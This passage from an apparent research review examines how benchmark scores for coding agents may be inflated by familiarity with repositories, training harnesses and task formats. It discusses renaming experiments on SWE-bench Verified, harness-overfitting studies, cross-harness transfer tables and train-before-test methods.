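Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points, which for DeepSeek was the entire drop. Rewording the issue didn't change the two OpenAI models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points, so the models don't seem to depend on an issue's exact wording, though they could still recognize a reworded issue by its content. Reordering and rewriting code had smaller effects, but Chen and colleagues applied them only to code that the gold patch touches, whereas renaming covered the whole repository.

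The agents also took more actions per task. GPT-5.4-mini went from 11 to 20, and DeepSeek from 46 to 100. More than 80% of the additional actions were moving around the repository, searching, reading and running small experiments. The rest were edits and tests.

The attempt at `django__django-11999` is an extreme example. The agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised version, and submitted the same patch both times. In the disguised version, the file that defines fields was `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py` and the generated method was called `render_%s_label`. The agent listed the Python files, looked through the top-level folders, and searched the source and tests for display-related methods. After finding the right code, it read configuration files and built a small reproduction of the bug to make sure.

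### Is it familiarity or the meaning of the names?

Programmers use names to work out what code does as well as to recognize code they have seen before. Someone who had never used Django could guess that a `QuerySet` has to do with database queries, but would take `LedgerSuite` for accounting software. Some of the substitutes are reasonable, such as `storage_engine` for `db`, but others, such as `anchor.py` for `base.py`, lose the original meaning. An agent might therefore do worse in the disguised repository even if it had never seen the original.

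Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguises themselves make tasks harder, using 110 issues from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguises, so they concluded that the disguises don't add difficulty.

The test is too small to support that conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model lost 24% of its successes. Losing the same proportion of its 19 successes here would mean solving four or five fewer tasks, a fall of about 4 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs at this success rate is about 5 points. Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces the noise, but a 4-point fall could still go unnoticed. A model that solves only 17% of tasks is also likely to be solving the easiest ones, where unhelpful names matter less.

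The action counts are better evidence for their view. The disguises increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new issues. If the agent had struggled mainly because the new names made less sense, it should have needed much more searching in both cases. Chen and colleagues also saw larger increases in old and widely used repositories, which models are more likely to know. However, the new issues come from different projects, and the right file may be easier to find in some of them.

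Results from a different type of task support the objection. Chen and colleagues applied the disguises to 144 questions about three projects outside SWE-bench (Conan, Reflex and Streamlink). GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, and renaming alone lowered it by 3.95 points. DeepSeek's average score fell by only 0.55 points. Changing the names therefore lowered at least one model's score outside SWE-bench's repositories. But the model may also know these public projects from pretraining, so the result doesn't separate the effect of losing meaningful names from the effect of losing familiar ones.

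Familiarity probably accounts for a good part of the drop on SWE-bench Verified, but the full 6.0 to 14.4 points is best read as an upper limit on the effect of the familiarity these disguises removed. Changing the names hurts both a model that knows how Django is organized and one that remembers the exact file and lines of an old fix. Chen and colleagues didn't compare old and new issues from the same repositories under disguise, so their results don't show how much of the drop came from knowing the repository and how much from having seen the task.

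## Training with the same harness and tools

Most teams that kept SWE-bench's repositories out of training still trained and tested their agents in the same harness. These agents have already practised using the tools they are tested with, even if they have never worked on the test repositories.

### How reward for a fix also rewards fluency in the harness

The tests grade only the patch, but the agent needs the harness to produce one. Because reinforcement learning rewards every token of a successful attempt equally, it strengthens more than the decisive edit:

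- **Call format.** The harness has to parse each action before it can run it. A malformed call achieves nothing, and an attempt with many of them tends to run out of steps. Successful attempts therefore contain more well-formed calls, and training makes that harness's syntax more likely.
- **Tool habits.** With SWE-agent's 100-line file viewer, it pays to search for a name before opening a long file. In a harness with only a shell, printing a whole function with one command might work better.
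- **Reliance on feedback.** An agent can come to rely on the syntax check in SWE-agent's editor, and then miss the same mistakes in a harness that has no such check.
- **Context trimming.** Some harnesses show the model its full history at every turn, while others cut old tool output or replace it with a summary. An agent that always sees everything has no reason to repeat a file path it will need later.

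*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the last point as c = H(s), where s is the state of the attempt, H is the harness and c is the text the model receives. Training changes the probability of an action given c, so the model learns from the state only as the harness presents it.

Their own runs show how much the harness can affect what a model learns. They trained copies of one model on the same 2,699 tasks in different harnesses. In the OpenHands SDK, the average response grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens, mostly because the agent took more turns. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, it grew only from 41,000 to 51,000.

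A simple model shows why a rising score can't reveal what the agent has learned. Let *f* be the chance that an attempt gets through the harness without a fatal mistake in using it, and *s* the chance of a correct fix given that it does:

resolve rate = f × s

If f = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the agent resolves 40% of tasks. Better tool use could raise f to 0.96, and better debugging could raise s to 0.6. Either change brings the resolve rate to 48%, so both earn the same reward from the tests. In a different harness, better debugging would still help, but better tool use might not.

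### Format, context and control flow

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes three forms of harness overfitting:

- **Format overfitting:** the model becomes tied to one way of writing actions. When the tool-calling protocol changes, the harness fails to parse many more of its calls.
- **Context-structure overfitting:** the model depends on the order in which the training harness arranges the history, and its behaviour gets worse when the layout changes.
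- **Control-flow overfitting:** the model relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect and when to stop, and fails to plan for itself in a harness that doesn't.

Kuaishou's team reports no measurements of the three forms, but it designed its training to counter them. It rewrote tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompts without changing what the tools do. It also ran reinforcement learning in several harnesses, including mini-swe-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands, which differ in how they accept tool calls, shorten the history and guide the agent.

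Part of the model's reward depends directly on tool use. The rules penalize tool calls with missing or wrong parameters, calls written in the wrong part of the output, and too many calls at once. Training uses several harnesses, so this part of the reward isn't tied to a single syntax, but it rewards the model for handling tools well whether or not it fixes the bug.

The team evaluated the model mainly in Claude Code, one of the training harnesses. Its results therefore don't show whether the variety worked.

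### Harness differences and harness-bound gains

A model can score differently in two harnesses without having overfit to either. Le and colleagues tested Seed-Coder-8B, a small open model, without training it further. It resolved 5.0% of SWE-bench Verified in a minimal harness, but 0.6% in both SWE-agent and Aider, another coding harness. In OpenHands and Qwen Code, every attempt ended in an error and produced no patch. These differences aren't inflation, because training in a particular harness didn't raise any of the scores.

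Inflation requires a gain from training that disappears when the harness changes. Let S be the score before training and S′ the score after it, with h the training harness and k a harness absent from training. The part of the gain tied to h is

[S′(h) − S(h)] − [S′(k) − S(k)]

Subtracting the earlier scores removes any fixed advantage one harness has over the other. In the example with f and s, if both harnesses start at 40%, better tool use that helps only in h gives (48 − 40) − (40 − 40) = 8 points of inflation, while better debugging gives none.

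The formula can mislead when the model copes much worse with k than with h from the start. If f is only 0.4 in k, raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 4 points in k and 8 in h. The formula then attributes 4 points to the harness, even though the agent has only got better at debugging. Small gains in a harness where the model was already weak are therefore poor evidence of overfitting.

### How far fine-tuning gains carry over

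Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared four fine-tuned models with the two models they started from, in four harnesses. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 13.6 and 21.0 points for the two starting models, and 27.8 to 44.2 points for the fine-tuned models. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the wider gaps.

A gap measured in points also tends to widen when all the scores rise. Qwen3-32B's worst score, 8.0%, was 28% of its best. For SERA-32B, a model fine-tuned from it, the worst score was 49% of the best, so the relative gap narrowed. The gain in each harness is more informative than the gap, and the table gives it in percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, calculated from the published scores.

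| Fine-tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego, trained in OpenHands | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |
| Nebius, trained in OpenHands | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |
| SERA-32B, trained in another setup | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| Nex-N1, trained on several formats | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |

The Nebius model best fits the idea that gains are tied to the training harness. It improved by 24.5 points in OpenHands but by only 6.4 to 19.2 in the other harnesses, although its starting scores were slightly higher in Claude Code and OpenCode than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego gained more in mini-swe-agent than in its training harness, but fell below its starting model in OpenCode. This drop is an extreme case of format overfitting, as OpenCode's parser couldn't read the model's tool calls and most of its attempts contained no usable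 action.

The OpenHands column is less reliable than the others because its scores for the fine-tuned models come from published reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran nearly all the other tests themselves. Differences in settings could have made the OpenHands gains look larger.

In a cleaner experiment, they collected 576 successful trajectories from GLM-4.7, a larger open model, running in Claude Code, and fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on them. In each trajectory, GLM-4.7 wrote a plan and then carried it out. They tested the fine-tuned model with and without a prompt to write its own plan first.

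| Harness | Before, no plan | After, no plan | Gain | Before, own plan | After, own plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (training) | 42.8% | 52.8% | +10.0 | 48.2% | 55.8% | +7.6 |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | +1.6 | 47.4% | 49.4% | +2.0 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | +3.8 | 37.2% | 42.4% | +5.2 |

Thangarajah and colleagues' student model gained 1.6 to 5.2 points in the unseen harnesses when the prompt was the same before and after training. They emphasize gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent, and conclude that the student learned a general planning skill. But those figures include the benefit of the planning prompt, because they compare the trained model using a plan with the untrained model using none.

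By the formula above, 6.2 to 8.4 points of the 10-point gain without a plan were tied to Claude Code, compared with 2.4 to 5.6 points with a plan. A weak harness can't explain much of this, because the starting scores are close. The uncertainty is large, though: with 500 tasks and independent runs, the standard error would be about 3 points for each gain and 4.5 for the difference between two gains. Using the same tasks throughout reduces it somewhat.

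They think mismatched planning conventions explain much of the loss between harnesses, which would make it a form of control-flow overfitting. When they gave the untrained model a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5, its score in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 57.8%. This shows that a good plan helps, but a stronger model that has explored the repository may also put much of the solution into its plan. They acknowledge that tool syntax, turn management and context handling also differed between harnesses, along with planning.

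The largest effect comes from *Orchard*. According to Le and colleagues, *Orchard* fine-tuned one model on mini-swe-agent trajectories and another on OpenHands trajectories, then tested both in both harnesses. The models resolved 53.5 to 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified in the harness they were trained on and 19.0 to 28.0% in the other, an average difference of about 32 points. An easier harness can't explain the difference, because each model did better in the harness it was trained on.

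### A controlled study with four training harnesses

All of these results come from training models to imitate a teacher. Le and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with Qwen3-8B. They collected 5,543 attempts at 183 SWE-Gym tasks in Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They first fine-tuned the model on successful trajectories from the same four harnesses, then trained copies of it on the recorded attempts. For the final test, they added a minimal harness not used in training.

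Attempts from several harnesses leave a choice about which ones to compare when calculating the advantage. The study tried both options. For an attempt at task *t* in harness *h*, with reward R,

Within: Â = (R − μ(t, h)) / σ(t, h)

Cross: Â = (R − μ(t)) / σ(t)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Within compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same task in the same harness, while Cross pools the attempts from all the harnesses.

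Suppose a model attempts a task four times in harness A and four times in harness B. It succeeds three times in A and once in B.

| Attempt | Within | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Success in A | +0.58 | +1 |
| Failure in A | −1.73 | −1 |
| Success in B | +1.73 | +1 |
| Failure in B | −0.58 | −1 |
| Average in A | 0 | +0.5 |
| Average in B | 0 | −0.5 |

Under Within, the advantages in each harness sum to zero, and the rare success in B gets the largest advantage. Under Cross, the average attempt in A gets a positive advantage only because the model does better there. If all four attempts in A succeeded and all four in B failed, Within would give every attempt zero and the model would learn nothing. Cross would give +1 to every step in A and −1 to every step in B, regardless of whether the step was clumsy or sensible.

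The model can't choose its harness, so Cross doesn't teach it to prefer A. But Cross may strengthen habits that work in A without showing whether they were better than the alternatives. A benefit of Cross is that the model also learns from attempts that provide no learning signal under Within. In the study, 55.1% of the attempts had an advantage of zero under Within, and none did under Cross.

Le and colleagues checked whether the advantages carried information about the harness by training a classifier to guess an attempt's harness from its advantage alone. The classifier beat a baseline with shuffled labels by 4.48 percentage points with Cross, but did no better than the baseline with Within.

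This made little difference to the final scores. The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, with two attempts per task in the training harnesses and eight in the unseen one.

| Model | Aider | OpenHands | Qwen Code | SWE-agent | Average of the four | Unseen harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 1.97% | 8.53% | 7.44% | 4.85% | 5.70% | 4.38% |
| Within | 1.66% | 10.24% | 6.94% | 5.86% | 6.18% | 4.28% |
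| Cross | 2.70% | 10.34% | 7.44% | 5.35% | 6.46% | 4.38% |

Reinforcement learning raised scores in the training harnesses by an average of 0.48 points with Within and 0.77 with Cross. The larger gain amounts to about four tasks out of 500, and its confidence interval includes zero after a correction for multiple comparisons. Neither method had a detectable effect in the unseen harness (−0.03 points for Within and +0.13 for Cross). Over three training runs of each, Cross scored 0.16 points higher than Within in that harness, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to +0.72.

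The choice of harness mattered far more. Average scores across six versions of the model, including the untrained one, ranged from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands, a difference of 7.13 points. This difference does not show whether training inflated any score.

The lack of a gain in the unseen harness is also weak evidence of overfitting. Cross's interval in that harness runs from −0.65 to +0.92 points, so the standard error is about 0.4. Even if the whole 0.77-point gain had carried over, the test would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. With four attempts per task, the estimate was +0.72 points, nearly the same as in the training harnesses, but the interval was wider.

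The model resolved only about 2 to 10% of the tasks, and stronger agents may behave differently. It also learned mainly from a fixed set of recorded attempts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model can try out a new habit in a harness and learn from the result, which might make overfitting worse. The study trained no model in only one harness, so it can't show whether using four helped.

### Testing stronger models in several harnesses

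Du and colleagues tested a stronger model, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses and compared it with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Kuaishou built it from.

| Harness | Starting model | KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63.4% | 66.8% | +3.4 |
| OpenHands SDK | 67.4% | 67.0% | −0.4 |
| OpenCode | 60.6% | 64.8% | +4.2 |

The model gained 3.4 points in Claude Code, where Kuaishou reports its results, but lost 0.4 in the OpenHands SDK. Du and colleagues take this as an example of how a gain in one harness may not carry over to another, but say they can't isolate the cause.

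The OpenCode result makes overfitting to Claude Code an unlikely explanation. The model gained most in OpenCode, which Kuaishou doesn't name among its training harnesses, though it does name OpenHands. The gap between the model's scores in its best and worst harnesses also shrank from 6.8 points to 2.2. Training in varied harnesses could have narrowed the gap by helping the model most where it had been weakest. The narrowing could also be due to chance, since the standard error of each change in score is about 3 points.

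*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether gains from reinforcement learning depend on the harness. Its method, HarnessAdapt-RL, changes the harness while the model trains. It starts with mini-swe-agent, which offers little beyond a shell. A stronger model reads the agent's attempts and proposes new tools and automatic messages. The system keeps a proposal if it raises either the success rate or the share of attempts usable for training without lowering the other.

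One such change shows how an agent could come to rely on a harness's feedback. In the second half of training, the agent was running fewer tests of its own. The stronger model changed the tool that prepares the patch so that it automatically ran related tests and reported any failures. An agent trained with this tool has less need to remember to test its work.

Tang and colleagues trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter model with the same kind of hints, one in the original harness and the other in the changing one. They then tested each copy in both harnesses without hints. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified.

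| Training harness | Tested in original harness | Tested in final harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Changing | 52.8% | 57.6% |

Across SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, training in the changing harness added 3.3 points when the agent kept the new tools (95% interval 1.4 to 5.1). When both copies used the original harness, the difference was 0.7 points (−0.9 to 2.3). The two effects differed by 2.5 points (1.0 to 4.2), so the extra gain depended largely on the new tools.

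Most of what the agent learned didn't depend on the new tools. In the original harness, which lacked those tools, the untrained model scored 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified and the copy trained in the changing harness scored 10.6 points higher. This is an easy test of transfer, though, because the final harness still contained everything in the original one. Tang and colleagues also trained each copy only once, and their intervals don't cover the variation between training runs.

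### Whether varied harnesses help

HarnessAdapt-RL shows that a changing harness can improve the combination of model and harness, but it wasn't designed to make the model less dependent on its tools. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) pursued that aim more directly in *Harness-S*. They created many variants of one harness, each meant to prevent particular kinds of failure. During training, the agent first attempted each task in the original harness. If every attempt failed, the system chose several variants likely to help, and the agent learned from new attempts in those instead.

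They compared this with training in a fixed mix of harnesses. The table gives average success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model, always tested in the original harness. AppWorld tasks involve using apps through code, and DBBench tasks involve databases.

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| Original harness only | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
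| Original harness, with more attempts after failure | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
| Fixed mix with Claude Code | 46.7% | 23.3% | 62.8% |
| Fixed mix with four variants | 47.8% | 24.4% | 61.9% |
| Variants only after failure (Harness-S) | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

Mixing harnesses throughout training lowered the scores on AppWorld and DBBench by 1 to 2 points and raised them on SWE-Gym by about the same amount. These differences are close to the variation between repeated runs of Harness-S. Using variants only after failure beat every alternative, including extra attempts in the original harness.

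The likely reason is that a success in one variant let the model learn from tasks on which every attempt had failed. On AppWorld, 79% of the groups used for training contained both successes and failures, compared with 65% in ordinary training. The benefit came from choosing a helpful harness at the right moment, not from variety alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter models in Claude Code and OpenClaw on AppWorld and SWE-Gym. The Harness-S model did best in every case. In Claude Code, it beat the model that had trained partly in Claude Code. Much of what it learned must therefore have been useful in other harnesses, although it scored lower there than in its original harness.

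Training in a particular harness can still raise an agent's scores in that harness a lot. *OpenForgeRL*, cited by Le and colleagues, trained one assistant in a harness called ZeroClaw and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The first gained 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex without having trained in either. The second gained 9.5 and 20.3 points in the same two harnesses. The comparison included no harness that was new to the second assistant, so it doesn't show whether training in several harnesses helps in an unfamiliar one.

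Nex-N1 was trained on several formats and, in the DCAS comparison, tested in different kinds of harness. It improved by 27.6 points in Claude Code but by less than 8 in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. Its training data differed from the other models' in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on several formats. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same number of attempts, one in a single harness and the other in several, and compare their gains in a harness that neither had used.

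## Training on the same kind of task

An agent that has never seen Django or the test harness may still have practised on thousands of GitHub issues with hidden tests, and so learned what such tasks are like. In SWE-bench's format, the issue describes a problem with the code, and the right response is always to change the source. Real issues can be resolved in other ways. On the ticket behind `django__django-11999`, Gibson wanted to document a workaround and leave the code alone. Django could legitimately have done that, but it would have failed the hidden test, and an agent used to the format would have no reason to consider it.

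It is hard to say how much of a training gain comes from this kind of knowledge, because learning the format, learning to use the harness and becoming more competent in general all raise the same score.

### What 491 trajectories taught

SWE-Gym is an early example of the difficulty. Fine-tuning on its 491 trajectories nearly tripled the 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified. Pan and colleagues also counted how often the agent repeated an action three times in a row and how often it left the repository's code unedited, two failures that have little to do with debugging.

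| Model size | Resolve rate | Stuck in a loop | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.8% → 10.6% | 39.6% → 21.0% | 45.8% → 33.8% |
| 14 billion | 4.0% → 16.4% | 32.1% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 7.0% → 20.6% | 29.4% → 23.8% | 9.5% → 13.8% |

Looping became rarer at all three model sizes. Attempts with no edit became rarer for the two smaller models but more common for the largest, which still improved the most.

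Less looping can explain only a little of the largest model's gain. If looping attempts always fail, the trained model's 20.6% success rate came entirely from the 76.2% of attempts that didn't loop, so it resolved 27% of those. At that rate, freeing 5.6% of attempts from loops would add 5.6 × 0.27 ≈ 1.5 points of the 13.6-point gain. The rest could come from general competence, such as keeping track of a goal over 30 turns. It could also come from skill with OpenHands, the harness used for both training and testing, or from knowledge of the format, such as expecting a small fix in one or two files.

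Moatless Tools, a second harness, has fixed stages that leave the model less to plan for itself than OpenHands does. On SWE-bench Lite, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model resolved 19.0% of tasks in Moatless Tools but only 3.0% in OpenHands. Fine-tuning raised the OpenHands score to 15.3%, still below the untrained model's score in Moatless Tools. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to run an open-ended attempt rather than from getting better at repairing code. But the stages of Moatless Tools were designed for fixing issues, so the harness itself supplies some knowledge of the format.

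Pan and colleagues also trained the model on its own successful attempts in Moatless Tools. After two rounds, the share of attempts with no edit fell from 24.3% to 9.7%, but the resolve rate rose only from 19.0% to 19.7%, which is two more tasks out of 300. The model learned to submit a patch more often, but nearly all the extra patches were wrong.

Later training sets produced much larger gains. Training on *SWE-smith*'s 5,016 trajectories raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%. Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 71,498 trajectories from Scale-SWE, and its score rose from 22% to 64%. Neither result separates the effect of learning the task format from the effects of learning the harness or gaining general skill, because each team used only one harness and one task format.

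### Bugs that look like SWE-bench's

If resemblance to the benchmark drives the gains, training tasks that resemble it more closely should produce larger gains. *SWE-smith* reports a partial test of this. The team drew 1,000 tasks from each of four kinds of bug, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful trajectories from each set. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified and the typical size of each kind of bug.

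| How the team made the bug | Median lines edited | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| A model reversed a real pull request | 14 | 9.2% |
| A model rewrote a function from its description | 24 | 8.8% |
| A program made random edits | 5 | 8.6% |
| A model inserted a mistake on request | 3 | 5.7% |

The SWE-smith team expected reversed pull requests to do best, because they are the most like SWE-bench. But their lead over random edits is only 0.6 points, or three tasks out of 500, and the standard error of such a difference is about 1.8 points. The only notable gap is between reversed pull requests and mistakes inserted on request, which came last, 3.5 points behind, or about twice the standard error. The small size of these mistakes probably isn't the reason, since random edits are nearly as small and did much better.

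The wording of the issue also mattered little. The team trained models on 259 trajectories from reversed pull requests, changing only the issue text. Original GitHub issues gave a score of 7.8%, issues written by a language model 7.7%, issues showing a failing test and its output 7.3%, and fixed templates 6.4%.

The format of the training tasks can strongly affect how an agent works, even when its score hardly changes. The model trained on issues written by a language model tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 test runs. The model trained on issues that showed a failing test did so in only 127, presumably because its teacher had seldom needed to.

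Matching the benchmark's difficulty made no clear difference either. The team rated tasks from 1 (easy) to 9 (hard), and SWE-bench averaged 5.01. Models trained on sets with average ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%. The two sets closest to SWE-bench's difficulty produced the lowest and highest scores.

A comparison across datasets supports the same conclusion. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified after training on 500 SWE-smith trajectories, while the same base model reached 20.6% after training on 491 SWE-Gym trajectories. SWE-Gym's tasks are constructed more like SWE-bench's, so resemblance to the benchmark can't have been decisive. However, the harnesses differed, and SWE-smith covers 128 projects, compared with 11 for SWE-Gym.

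All of this evidence concerns variations within one format. Every training task gave the agent a repository and a bug description, and trajectories were selected using tests. The results suggest that an exact match in bugs or wording adds little, but they can't show how much the shared format adds.

### "Training on the test task"

The best evidence on format comes from question answering. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" for practices that use knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, even if no test question appears in the data. These include adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing a mixture of pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores.

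They tested 56 base models, meaning models that their developers had pretrained but not fine-tuned. One benchmark was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and the other was GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. They chose November 2023 as a dividing line because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. To compare newer and older models fairly, they fitted

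A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used for its pretraining, c is the level below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards, θ was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark.

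They checked the method by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same data, to give the copies a lead much like the one newer models had. That lead disappeared when they trained both the copies and the originals further.

Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the form of the questions, so some of the older models' gain on GSM8K was probably improved mathematical skill. Equal scores after training therefore don't prove that the newer models had led only because they were familiar with that form.

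A second experiment avoids this objection by changing only the format of the questions. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format. The model's answer is whichever option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and it never sees the options listed together. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. When the researchers put MMLU's questions in cloze format, the newer models' lead became small and insignificant.

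Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models' advantage on MMLU probably came from skill at multiple-choice questions. This advantage is a form of environment-level contamination if people read the score as a measure of knowledge. Equal preparation also changed the GSM8K ranking, moving models by an average of 7.7 places and one model by 21.

### Training every model before the test

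Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's own training set before testing it, which meant 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then measured how far pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

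With the preparation, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This suggests that different amounts of practice had affected the original scores, since otherwise equal practice should have made little difference to the rankings.

This approach measures what a model can achieve after preparation, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. It is less informative about how the model performs as released. It also requires suitable training data and models that outsiders can fine-tune, which rules out some commercial models. None of the 24 benchmarks tests agents.

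The choice of preparation data also matters. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Instead of fine-tuning, they propose reinforcement learning in two stages. The model is first trained on a single question with a known answer. It is then trained on the benchmark's questions without their answers, and an answer is rewarded when it agrees with the majority of the model's own attempts.

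They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models went through the same two stages, the lead almost vanished. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a much stronger model, still kept an advantage.

Practising on the test questions, even without the answers, is instance-level contamination by the definition used here. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of the questions and testing on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same. That check can't detect answers memorized in pretraining, because they would help on both halves. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that this model had almost certainly trained on MATH-500. But Wang and Heckel also found a small gap on other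 benchmarks, including the 2025 questions of the AIME competition, which postdate the model. They saw a similar pattern with Llama models, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Coding agents pose a further problem, because a base model usually can't operate a harness at all. *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which AI agents post-train base models for particular benchmarks, shows how much a score can depend on this. The largest gains were in function calling, where a model has to request a tool in the right form. Base models scored 1.5%, and the models that Claude Opus 4.6 trained scored 75.9%. A good deal of that gain must come from learning how to write the calls.

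Fine-tuning every model first would remove such differences, but *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) argues that repeated fine-tuning is costly and changes the model under evaluation. It proposes adapting the harness instead, so that a base model can work by continuing a text.

### What developers say about matching the test

Some developers describe in technical reports how they shape their training data to suit benchmarks, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected examples. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering, while Google and Meta used benchmark results to help choose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) goes further by selecting pretraining documents for their similarity to benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked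 documents were only moderately similar to those examples, so this selection mostly favours related material over copied questions.

Developers of agent training sets have made similar statements. Pan and colleagues say they built SWE-Gym "in close alignment with SWE-Bench". Surge AI, which sells training data, says its coding tasks mirror the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It also says it didn't select the tasks to improve a benchmark score.

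Researchers disagree about whether training on the same kind of task as an evaluation is improper. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls it "biased overtraining" and treats it as a way to deceive an evaluation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to athletes' training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The second view is more practical for coding agents, because a developer can hardly train an agent to fix bugs without giving it bugs to fix and some way to check the result.

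### Surge AI's evidence for broader skills

The strongest evidence that such training teaches more than a format comes from Surge AI itself. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to change a real repository, and hidden tests graded the result. The other 700 were command-line tasks with hidden checks.

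The model went through the tasks once, with eight attempts at each. Its reward was

R = (share of the requested behaviour that passes), or 0 if any existing behaviour breaks

An attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25, while one that met all 12 but broke an old test earned 0. Partial credit lets the model learn from tasks it never fully solves.

Mehta and colleagues then tested the model on six benchmarks. Training had used a simple harness modelled on mini-swe-agent.

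| Benchmark | Difference from training | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | None in format or harness | 60.1% | 64.8% | +4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% | +12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New harness (Terminus 2) | 67.4% | 82.0% | +14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, internet access | 1.4% | 12.1% | +10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
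| Terminal-Bench 4 | As Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | +7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | Jobs lasting hours, new harness (Claude Code) | 5.0% | 25.0% | +20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

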